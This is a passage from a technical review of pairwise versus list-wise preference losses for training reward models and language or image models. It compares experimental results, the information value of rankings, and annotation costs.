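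The same paper notes that for three or more responses, the list-wise loss carries more information than any single pair from the list. However, a developer who has the whole list can train on all of its pairs. *Follow the Winners* (De Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) notes that DPO's inventors had already sketched the list-wise version in an appendix.

DPO's inventors published no experiments with that version. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested it against six other losses on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts and answering requests helpfully. For each prompt, a language model with 770 million parameters wrote eight responses. A larger model, trained on human preferences, compared every pair, and each response's label was its average probability of winning. All seven losses used the same responses and labels, and the pairwise losses used every pair.

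Every loss had the same learning rate, batch size and $\beta$. For each run, Liu and colleagues kept the version that did best according to the labelling model. They then measured how often the labelling model and PaLM 2, a separate language model, each rated the trained model's answers above a reference text. The table gives these win rates in per cent with 95% intervals.

| Loss | Summaries, labelling model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, labelling model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
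| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise logistic | 88.5 ± 0.7 | 67.1 ± 1.2 | 91.1 ± 0.7 | 44.8 ± 1.0 |
| ListMLE | 88.3 ± 0.8 | 67.1 ± 1.1 | 90.6 ± 0.7 | 43.3 ± 1.0 |
| Pairwise hinge | 87.2 ± 0.8 | 67.2 ± 1.2 | 89.7 ± 0.7 | 42.1 ± 1.0 |
| ListNet | 75.4 ± 1.0 | 58.6 ± 1.2 | 73.2 ± 1.1 | 28.9 ± 1.0 |
| LambdaLoss | 90.6 ± 0.7 | 68.3 ± 1.1 | 92.6 ± 0.6 | 47.9 ± 1.0 |

The pairwise logistic loss and ListMLE perform equally well on summaries. On dialogue, the pairwise loss scores 1.5 points higher with PaLM 2 as the judge, which is about the largest gap that the choice of test prompts could explain. The confidence intervals are about as wide as the number of test prompts alone would predict, so they probably leave out variation between training runs.

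With a language model of 11 billion parameters, the pairwise loss and ListMLE scored within half a point of each other on all four measures. Human raters also saw little difference when they were shown one answer from each of three models. On summaries, they picked the pairwise model's answer as the best 19% of the time and ListMLE's 16%. On dialogue, they picked each of the two 20% of the time.

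Liu and colleagues also trained on human rankings, using about 2,600 prompts with three responses each. The pairwise loss won 25.5% of the time and ListMLE 23.5%, a difference of only three answers on the 155 test prompts.

The rankings in the main experiment came from sorting averaged probabilities, so they had little of the random variation that Plackett–Luce assumes. ListMLE's theoretical advantage comes from averaging out that variation, so the lack of it may be one reason the advantage didn't appear. Liu and colleagues instead attribute ListMLE's weak results to the fact that it doesn't use the numerical labels. The pairwise logistic loss doesn't use them either, so this can't explain any difference between the two.

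Both losses may have lost to LambdaLoss because they use only the order of the labels, while LambdaLoss also uses their values. LambdaLoss is the pairwise logistic loss with a different weight on each pair. The weight grows with the difference between the two labels and with how much the pair's order affects the top of the model's current ranking. The labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 give the same ranking as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, so ListMLE treats the two lists alike. If the positions are the same, LambdaLoss gives the pair of first and last items about 50 times as much weight in the first list as in the second. Liu and colleagues got their best results when the weights used both labels and positions. They class LambdaLoss as list-wise because its weights depend on the whole list, but a developer could implement it by adding weights to existing pairwise code.

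By contrast, in Tang and Feng's experiment, their softmax loss beat DPO on the implied pairs, though overfitting may account for some of the gap.

These results may not carry over to reward models. In direct training, a score also measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, so a loss that widens the gaps between scores more also changes the model more. A higher win rate may therefore come from the size of the change instead of from learning people's preferences better. A reward model's scores can grow without changing the language model until someone uses them for reinforcement learning.

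### Is the gain from the list or from the numbers?

In *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (May 2026), Wang, Ermon and colleagues addressed this question for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Their method, Diffusion LAIR, trains the image generator directly. They grouped the images in Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of human choices, into lists of up to 30 for the same prompt. The reward model PickScore then gave each image a numerical reward $r_i$.

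The method first turns the rewards into weights. For a list of $N$ images,

$$w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}-\frac1N.$$

Images that are good for their list get positive weights and the rest get negative ones, and a smaller $\tau$ puts more of the weight on the best image. The loss is

$$L=-\sum_i w_i s_i+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i s_i^2.$$

Here $s_i$ measures how much better the model being trained denoises image $i$ than the original model does. The first term raises $s_i$ for good images and lowers it for bad ones. The second term penalizes large changes, so the loss is lowest at $s_i = Nw_i/(2\lambda)$. Every image therefore has a finite target, whereas RankNet and ListMLE can keep widening the gaps between scores.

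Diffusion LAIR did better than earlier methods on most measures, but Wang and colleagues used most of the rival models as released, so the training data and settings differed. Their tests of reduced versions of their own method are more informative. One version kept the order of the images but replaced the rewards with evenly spaced values, and another kept only the identity of the best image. They also reimplemented RankDPO, an earlier method that learns from the order alone. The scores below come from two automatic judges of image quality, PickScore and ImageReward. Of these, only PickScore supplied the training rewards.

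| Training | PickScore | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 21.243 | 0.165 |
| RankDPO, order only | 21.642 | 0.398 |
| Diffusion LAIR, order only | 21.726 | 0.579 |
| Diffusion LAIR, best image only | 21.935 | 0.780 |
| Diffusion LAIR, numerical rewards | 21.992 | 0.811 |

Using only the identity of the best image gave 92% of the full method's gain on PickScore and 95% on ImageReward. Using the full ranking gave about 64% on both. The numerical rewards therefore helped, but most of the gain came from identifying the best image, and ranking the other images did not make up for leaving out the rewards.

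Even spacing may have hurt the order-only version. If $\tau$ stayed at 0.05, the best image in a list of 30 received about half of the positive share before centring, and the second-best received a quarter. The version given only the best image assigned it nearly all of the share. The two versions therefore differed in how much weight they gave the best image as well as in the information they used, and a smaller $\tau$ might have brought them closer together.

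Longer lists made little difference. On 100 test prompts, the PickScore was 21.886 with lists of at most two images, 21.909 with eight, 21.960 with sixteen and 21.950 with thirty. Two images per list gave most of the improvement, even though longer lists put more images in each training step. Wang and colleagues give no error bars for these results, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. They also don't compare their method with Diffusion LPO, which fits a Plackett–Luce loss to ranked images and would have been the closest equivalent of ListMLE.

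### Why the triplet loss is missing

None of these experiments trains a triplet loss alongside the other two. The triplet loss requires data on which responses are alike, and a ranking such as "A over B over C" doesn't show this. If B were the anchor, A the positive and C the negative, training would pull B towards A and away from C, even though B might be more like C.

The triplet loss becomes a hinge loss on the score gap if the anchor is an ideal response, or if the anchor is the prompt and the score is the negative distance between prompt and response. That leaves the hinge loss to compare with the logistic loss, as Liu and colleagues did. The two losses did equally well on summaries judged by PaLM 2, and the hinge loss scored 1.3 to 2.7 points lower on the other three measures.

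That result is weak evidence against hinge losses in general, because Liu and colleagues fixed the margin at 1. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the preferred response has to become about 500 million times more likely relative to the rejected one before the hinge loss reaches zero. The hinge loss differs from the logistic loss mainly in that it stops widening the gap between responses once the gap reaches the margin, and that may rarely have happened here. A fair test would tune the margin for the hinge loss and the training length for the logistic loss.

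A genuine triplet loss needs people to judge similarity rather than preference, so a test that includes it has to compare the questions people are asked as well as the losses. Bobu and colleagues did this in their simulations of SIRL.

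## When is a list-wise objective worth its cost?

Once people have ranked the responses, ListMLE takes almost no extra effort to use, but it also gains little over a pairwise loss that uses all the pairs. Most of the effort goes into collecting the rankings, which is worthwhile mainly when annotators spend more time reading responses than choosing between them.

Three costs matter here: annotators' time, computing, and the need to keep each list together in one training batch.

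### Computing and batching

A reward model scores each response once, whichever loss the developers use, so a ranking of nine responses takes nine forward passes (runs of the network from input to score). The loss is then arithmetic on those nine scores, and it makes no practical difference to computing time whether it has 8 terms, as in ListMLE, or 36, as in RankNet.

Training takes more compute when developers split the rankings into pairs and shuffle the pairs from all prompts together. Each response in a ranking of K then appears in K − 1 pairs scattered over different batches, and the network has to score it again for each pair because the weights have changed in between. A ranking of four responses takes 12 passes through the network instead of 4, and a ranking of nine takes 72 instead of 9.

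Shuffling the comparisons also made InstructGPT's reward model overfit. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that each of a prompt's K responses could contribute to K − 1 separate updates. With nine responses, one pass through the data therefore used each response eight times, and this reward model overfitted quickly whenever it saw data more than once. Keeping each prompt's pairs together stopped the overfitting and improved accuracy on held-out data. Each batch had 64 prompts, so it could contain up to 2,304 comparisons among 576 responses.

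ListMLE would have needed the same number of forward passes as InstructGPT's pairwise loss. Its only advantage here is that it takes each ranking as a whole, so nobody can mistakenly split the rankings into pairs and shuffle them.

Processing a whole list together takes more memory than processing a pair. InstructGPT's developers allowed 1,000 tokens for a prompt and 1,000 for a response. The network reads the prompt again with each response, so a ranking of nine could take up 18,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 for a pair. If the hardware can't hold the intermediate results for all nine, developers can score the responses one at a time, compute the loss from the nine scores, and run the network a second time to get the gradients. Each batch also covers fewer prompts. A batch of 576 responses covers 64 prompts if they are in rankings of nine, but could cover 288 if they are in separate pairs.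 A pairwise loss has the same drawbacks if it uses all the pairs from a ranking together.

Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends averaging the loss over the pairs from each prompt, so that prompts with more responses don't dominate. This loses some precision, because long rankings then get too little weight for the amount of information they contain.

### How many pairs is a ranking worth?

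A ranking of nine responses implies 36 comparisons, but they overlap, so it provides only about as much information as 12 separate ones. This follows from the earlier efficiency calculation, in which a choice among $m$ equally good responses added information in proportion to $1-1/m$. On that scale, a separate pair adds 1/2 and a full ranking of $K$ responses adds $K-H$, where $H = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K$.

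One pair has a value of 1/2, so dividing a ranking's value by 1/2 shows that ranking K responses is worth $2(K-H)$ separate pairs, where $H = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/K$. If the person names only the best of the K responses, that choice is worth $2(K-1)/K$ pairs, which is always less than 2.

| K | Pairs implied | Value with ListMLE | Value with pairwise loss on all pairs | Value of naming only the best |
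| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.34 | 10.80 | 1.78 |

The pairwise loss already captures most of the information in a ranking. At K = 9, a ranking provides 10.8 times as much information as a single pair when both are fitted with the pairwise loss, and switching to ListMLE adds another 14%. InstructGPT's reward model had about 33,000 training prompts. If every prompt had come with a ranking of nine responses, ListMLE could in theory have matched the pairwise loss's precision with about 4,000 fewer rankings. With rankings of four, it could have used about 2,000 fewer.

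These values don't change much when the responses differ in quality. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, a ranking of three responses is worth 2.43 randomly chosen pairs instead of 2.33.

The same quantity appears in a lower bound that Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, proved for the Plackett–Luce model. If $u$ people each rank K of $n$ items, then for any method that is right on average, the worst-case total squared error of the scores is at least

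$$\frac{1}{1-H/K}\cdot\frac{(n-1)^2}{uK}.$$

The product $uK$ is the total number of responses that people read. The first factor is 4 for pairs and approaches 1 for very long lists. So for the same amount of reading, rankings can lower this bound by a factor of 1.6 when K is 3, 1.9 when K is 4 and 2.7 when K is 9, but never by a factor of more than 4.

Hajek and colleagues also prove that if the items are assigned to people at random, maximum likelihood and the pairwise loss on all pairs both come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible error. So does the pairwise loss if developers split each ranking into pairs that share no items. But these bounds don't account for constant factors, which can be large. For example, splitting a ranking of nine items this way leaves four pairs, which keep only about a third of the ranking's information.

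### The break-even time

A ranking of $K$ responses is worth collecting if it takes less than $2(K-H)$ times as long as a separate comparison, where $H = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/K$. The limit is 3.8 times for four responses and 12.3 times for nine.

Whether people can rank that fast depends on how they spend their time. If they spend it all reading, nine responses take 4.5 times as long as two, which is well within the limit. If they spend it all choosing, ranking is too slow, because sorting nine responses by comparing two at a time takes more than 18 comparisons on average, whatever the method, and is worth only 12.3. Sorting four takes more than 4.5 comparisons and is worth 3.8. When responses are close in quality, a ranking therefore saves time only because the annotator reads each response once and uses it in several comparisons.

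Suppose an annotator takes 20 seconds to read a prompt, 30 seconds to read each response and 10 seconds to decide between two responses. A separate comparison then takes 90 seconds. Ranking four responses takes about 187 seconds, while separate comparisons would take 345 seconds to give the same information. For nine responses, the times are about 475 and 1,111 seconds. Rankings of four and nine therefore give 1.8 and 2.3 times as much information per minute as separate comparisons. These figures assume that annotators remember what they have read and stay equally careful throughout.

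InstructGPT's developers introduced rankings to speed up the collection of comparisons. In their interface, annotators first rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered a series of yes-or-no questions about it, for example whether it gave harmful advice. They had already read every response before ranking them, so the ranking added only the time needed to decide the order.

Ranking didn't noticeably reduce agreement between annotators. Those who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. In an earlier project on summaries, which used pairwise comparisons, the researchers agreed 73% of the time. The tasks and people differed, so the comparison only rules out a drastic effect.

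*Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022) reports timings for ranking 50 medical images. A sorting program chose which two images to show next and needed 206 to 211 comparisons, compared with 1,225 for every possible pair. This cut the number of comparisons by 83%, but an expert's total time by only 58%, from 25.1 to 10.6 minutes, because each comparison took 3.17 seconds instead of 1.23. Comparisons probably took longer because sorting more often pairs images that are close in quality. Agreement between raters rose slightly, from 0.71 to 0.77 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

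A developer who estimates effort by counting comparisons would therefore overestimate the saving. The experiment also compared sorting with judging every pair, which few developers would do. It used images, which take much less time to inspect than a long answer takes to read. Even for short texts such as image captions, Minni and colleagues found that reading took up a significant part of the roughly ten seconds people spent on each judgement.

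Sorting is most useful when the judgements are reliable. If A certainly beats B and B certainly beats C, then A beats C and nobody needs to ask. That inference is weak when people are close to guessing, which is the case the break-even calculation covers. Choi and colleagues found that robots learned more from sorted lists than from the same number of separate comparisons. This does not contradict the calculation, because in their main experiments a program gave the answers and made no mistakes.

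Ties reduce the value of a ranking. If someone ranks A first and B and C equal, and the developers drop the tie, the ranking is worth 1.33 pairs instead of 2.33. InstructGPT's developers encouraged annotators to mark ties and then dropped the ties. Annotators differ in how often they use them. In Zhao and colleagues' study of paintings, individual experts called between 0% and 25.7% of comparisons ties, and those who used more ties tended to agree less with the group.

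### More responses or more prompts?

The figure of 12.3 pairs depends on responses differing in the same ways for every prompt. If they differ mainly in accuracy for one prompt and tone for another, a reward model can learn more from twelve pairs, each from a different prompt, than from a single ranking of nine responses. In a linear reward model, nine responses to one prompt can reveal the weights of at most eight independent combinations of features, while twelve pairs from different prompts can reveal twelve.

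Separate pairs also limit the damage when an annotator misunderstands a prompt, because the mistake can spoil only one of the twelve pairs instead of a whole ranking. The twelve pairs can also go to twelve people, which matters if their tastes differ. But each new prompt takes time to read, so rankings have a larger advantage when prompts are long, as in requests to summarise an article.

### Picking the best and ranking the rest

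Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, studied a learner that chooses which items to show. There are $n$ items, and in each round the learner shows K of them and gets an answer that follows Plackett–Luce. It has to find a nearly best item, meaning one that beats the true best with probability above $\tfrac12-\epsilon$, and may fail with probability at most $\delta$. They proved that the number of rounds it needs is at least of the order of

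$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta \;\text{ for the winner only}, \qquad \frac{n}{m\epsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta \;\text{ for the top } m \text{ in order}.$$

The first expression doesn't contain K, so showing nine items and learning only the winner is no faster than showing two, apart from constant factors. A larger set tests more items at once, but a good item is less likely to win against more rivals, and the two effects cancel. With a full ranking, $m$ equals K and the minimum number of rounds is K times smaller. Saha and Gopalan give algorithms that come within a logarithmic factor of these limits by breaking the answers into pairs, so even the full benefit of ranked feedback doesn't require a list-wise loss.

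These results are per round, and a round with nine responses takes 4.5 times as much reading as a round with two. Naming the best of nine gives as much information as 1.78 pairwise comparisons, so it gives only 40% as much per response read. It makes sense when people look at all the options anyway, as users do when they pick one of several generated images. An annotator who has already read nine responses should at least rank the next few as well, since ordering the top three gives as much information as 5.2 pairwise comparisons.

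### Do longer rankings help when a reward model has to generalise?

Saha and Gopalan's learner estimates a separate strength for each item, but a reward model has to learn features that carry over to new prompts and responses. Until recently, the error bounds for this case got worse as the ranking length $K$ grew. For example, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's bound for ListMLE has a factor of $K^4$ under the square root.

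Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, proved a bound that improves as the ranked list gets longer. In each round, their algorithm, M-AUPO, receives a random prompt and chooses which responses to show. It starts with the pair whose comparison would be most informative given the data so far. It then adds responses one at a time, up to a maximum of K, as long as the average uncertainty of the set doesn't fall. A person ranks the set, and the algorithm updates its linear reward model.

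The error is the average reward lost by choosing the response that the model scores highest instead of the truly best one. After $T$ rounds with sets of $K$ responses and $d$ features, the error is at most of the order of $d/\sqrt{KT}$, ignoring logarithms and terms that shrink faster. Going from two responses to nine therefore lowers the bound as much as running 4.5 times as many rounds. No algorithm can do better than the order of $d/(K\sqrt T)$, which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of $\sqrt K$. The upper bound is probably closer to the truth, because the information in a ranking grows roughly in proportion to $K$.

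The upper bounds for the Plackett–Luce loss and the pairwise loss on all pairs differ only in a term that shrinks faster than the rest as $T$ grows. This term has an extra factor of $K^4$ for the Plackett–Luce loss. Upper bounds can't show which loss is more accurate.

Lee and colleagues also ran both versions on artificial data with 5 features and 100 possible responses per prompt. Over 20 runs, the error fell as K rose from 2 to 10 with either loss. The table shows the error after 200 rounds with at most five responses per set.

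| How the responses were chosen | Plackett–Luce loss | Pairwise loss, all pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M-AUPO | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Random sets | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Always two responses, one of them the current favourite | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The pairwise version of M-AUPO did better, which Lee and colleagues attribute to how the algorithm chooses sets. With the Plackett–Luce loss, it has to average over all the rankings a person might give, and it approximated this average with five simulated rankings. The other rows support their explanation. With random sets, the results for the two losses differ by only 0.01. They also differ by 0.01 in the last row, where the losses are mathematically identical, so a difference of that size means nothing.

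The simulated rankings also account for most of the difference in running time. With K = 10, 200 rounds took 6.89 seconds with the Plackett–Luce loss and 1.31 seconds with the pairwise loss. A developer who isn't using the loss to choose sets wouldn't have this extra running time.

Lee and colleagues then tested the pairwise version on two collections of questions with ready-made answers, using an existing reward model to simulate the rankings. Larger sets helped here too. But on Nectar, which has seven answers per question, the algorithm showed only 4.76 on average when it could have shown all seven. It left some out even though it didn't count the annotator's time, because adding them would have lowered the set's average uncertainty.

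### Rankings from AI judges

An AI judge doesn't get tired and can rank several items in one query, so rankings seem like an easy way to get more information from each query. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, in which GPT-5.6 Luna ranked images of a robot arm, allows a direct comparison between rankings and single pairs. Each robot in the table learned from 728 queries, and the figures are average success rates over five runs.

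| What each query asked for | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The better of two images | 89% | 39% | 38% | 55% |
| A ranking of three (ListMLE) | 74% | 40% | 22% | 45% |
| A ranking of four (ListMLE) | 86% | 48% | 41% | 58% |
| A ranking of five (ListMLE) | 81% | 54% | 26% | 54% |

In theory, a ranking of five images is worth 5.4 pairs, yet the rankings had no consistent advantage. Training on all the pairs from each ranking, which the study also tried, gave no consistent advantage either. Results varied widely between runs, with standard errors of up to about 20 points, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Forced guesses between similar images may also have made the rankings less reliable. Comparing equal numbers of queries favours the rankings, because each ranking query contains five images and each pair query contains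 two.

The study also tested a smaller budget on Drawer Open, with one ranking of three per round instead of four.

| Method | Queries | Average success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rankings of three, ListMLE | 182 | 49% |
| Rankings of three, all pairs | 182 | 55% |
| Single pairs | 728 | 89% |
| Single pairs, with a written analysis first | 1,456 | 92% |

The researchers stress that ListMLE matched or beat the last method in two of the five runs with an eighth of the queries, and that its lower averages were not significantly different from those of the pairwise methods (p = 0.093 and 0.116). I don't find this reassuring, because a gap of 40 points can easily miss significance with five runs per method, and ListMLE's individual results ranged from 0% to 85%. ListMLE also received less information. By the formula above, 182 rankings of three are worth about 425 pairs, well short of 728. The test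 therefore shows that too little feedback makes training unreliable, but not whether rankings save money. A fair test would keep the total price of the queries the same.

### Choosing what to rank

In the Meta-World study, the clearest reduction in queries came from choosing images from different stages of the task. ListMLE reached 93% success on Drawer Open this way with 182 queries, while the method that used the most queries needed 1,456 to reach about the same level. On Door Close, the same selection method reached only 25% with 182 rankings and 62% with 910, so choosing images well doesn't always remove the need for more feedback.

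In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) treat the choice of sets of items as an experimental design problem. They describe each item by its features and each possible set by the differences between its items' features, then look for the mix of sets that maximises the determinant of the combined information matrix. A larger determinant means a smaller range of reward models is compatible with the data.

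The difficulty is the number of possible sets, which is about 17 trillion for ten items out of a hundred. DopeWolfe starts with an initial mix of sets and looks at a random sample of sets in each step. It then gives more weight in the mix to the sampled set that would add the most information. A thousand steps took about 27 minutes for sets of three out of a hundred, though about a hundred steps were usually enough.

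On three question-answering collections with simulated feedback, sets chosen by DopeWolfe led to more accurate rankings than sets chosen at random or by clustering. Sets of three did better than sets of two for the same number of queries, even though the paper's error bound gets worse as the set size K grows. DopeWolfe also beat random selection when the answers came from stored rankings. Thekumparampil and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rank the chosen sets, so the experiments don't show whether those sets take people longer to rank.

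DopeWolfe's design depends only on the features, so developers can compute it before collecting any feedback. M-AUPO also takes into account how close the responses' current scores are, which matters because a comparison that goes the same way 99% of the time carries only about 4% as much information as an even one. The best sets contain responses that differ in content but are close in quality.

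In tests by Lee and colleagues, DopeWolfe narrowly beat M-AUPO with only one prompt. With 100 prompts, DopeWolfe did worse than random selection because it treats each prompt separately and can't use what it has learned from the others. A reward model for a language model has to handle many prompts, so M-AUPO's setting is more relevant.

Choosing sets this way doesn't cause the bias that comes from keeping only best–worst pairs, because the developers choose the responses before anyone ranks them.

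### Which loss suits which feedback

| Feedback | Suitable loss | Reason or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate pairs | Pairwise logistic loss | ListMLE is identical for two responses |
| Several votes on each pair | Pairwise logistic loss with the vote share as its target | Keeps the degree of disagreement |
| Careful full rankings of 3 to 9 responses | ListMLE, or pairwise logistic loss on all pairs | ListMLE needs about 4% to 12% fewer rankings in theory; either way, keep each list in one batch |
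| Full rankings with careless lower places | Top-k ListMLE | Use only the places that people chose carefully |
| The top few of K, in order | Top-k ListMLE | Include the unranked responses as competitors |
| Only the best of K | Top-1 ListMLE, or pairwise logistic loss on the winner against each other response | Worth at most two pairs, so best when people see all K anyway |
| Rankings with many ties | Pairwise logistic loss with ties set to 50:50 | Avoids inventing an order |
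| Numerical scores for several responses per prompt | Squared error on score differences within each prompt | Uses the size of the gaps and cancels differences between prompts |
| Judgements of which responses are alike | Triplet loss for the embedding, then pairwise logistic loss on some preferences | Similarity alone doesn't show which response is better |
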